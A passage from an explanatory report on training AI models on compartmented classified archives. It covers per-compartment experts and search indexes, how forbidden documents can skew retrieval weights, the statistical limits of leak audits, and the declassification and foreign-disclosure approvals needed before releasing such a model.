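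Officials can approve separate experts if no restricted data reaches any shared component, including the router, and each expert stays off machines that serve uncleared users. An analyst cleared for both compartments may run both experts if officials have considered what the combination reveals.

The official who controls access to the China compartment must decide whether to accept any remaining risk to its sources. The manager of the Iraq site can't make that decision, even if the Iraq site would gain the most from the model. For example, if timing reveals when the China site is active, the China official might insist on fixed-length rounds or refuse to let the sites train together.

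Pooling the archives in one facility doesn't remove the need for this decision. A small team cleared for both could find duplicates and mislabelled reports, and could train the experts without exposing updates to an outside aggregator. But a single model trained there would still contain information from both compartments when it left. A single intruder could also reach both archives.

Retrieval is probably the best starting point, as long as the search system respects compartments. Many search engines give more weight to words that are rare in the library. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 reports an analyst may read contain the word "Heron". A common formula takes the natural logarithm of total reports divided by reports containing the word, which gives "Heron" a weight of 6.9. If the engine also counts 990 forbidden reports that all contain the word, the weight falls to 2.4. The forbidden reports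 could therefore change the analyst's search results even if the system never shows them. Building a separate index for each compartment prevents this.

Retrieval also makes changes easier. If an analyst loses access to China reports, the system can stop retrieving them at the next question. A corrected label can take effect just as quickly, whereas an expert trained on a mislabelled report would need retraining. Agencies can also replace the underlying model without training new experts, which matters because the Pentagon wants several suppliers. Its technology chief called reliance on any one partner "irresponsible" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

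#### Unclassified or foreign users

Officials should normally refuse a request to offer a model trained on classified data to unclassified users. The weights must be declassified first, and 150,000 source documents may have many different originators. An official who can declassify one agency's documents can't necessarily declassify another's. Restricted Data would need separate approval under the Atomic Energy Act.

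An audit is especially weak evidence here because there are so many users. If testers try 10,000 representative prompts and find no leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. If each of the 1.3 million people who used GenAI.mil in its first five months entered one prompt, that rate would produce about 390 leaks. A foreign intelligence service would also choose its prompts far more carefully than an ordinary user.

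Putting the model behind a filtered chat service reduces what users can do with it, but the classified material still influences the answers. Releasing the weights is worse because nobody can take them back. Under Part 2001, information declassified without proper authority remains classified, and the agency must try to restore the controls. After a properly authorised release, an agency may reclassify information only if it can reasonably recover it without drawing undue attention, which thousands of downloaded copies would make practically impossible.

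Sharing the model with foreign users requires further approvals, whatever its epsilon. Sharing classified information with an ally needs a foreign-disclosure decision, and sharing Restricted Data generally requires an agreement for cooperation under the Atomic Energy Act. Sharing unclassified technical data may require an export licence.

Pooling the training data doesn't change the release decision, because the weights still depend on classified files. A training environment like the one in the Pentagon plan that The Decoder describes would protect the data during training, but the trained copy would have to stay on suitable classified systems. The base model can remain available to the public if nothing from the training goes back into it.

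For unclassified users, the agency can train a separate model on material already cleared for release, or retrieve passages from that material. If the classified archive contains a useful fact, such as a corrected melting point, an official can review that fact on its own and add it to the public collection. For an ally, the agency can treat documents already approved for that country as another compartment with its own expert or library. A reviewer should still check what the collection reveals as a whole, since the ally may be able to combine documents that different offices approved separately.
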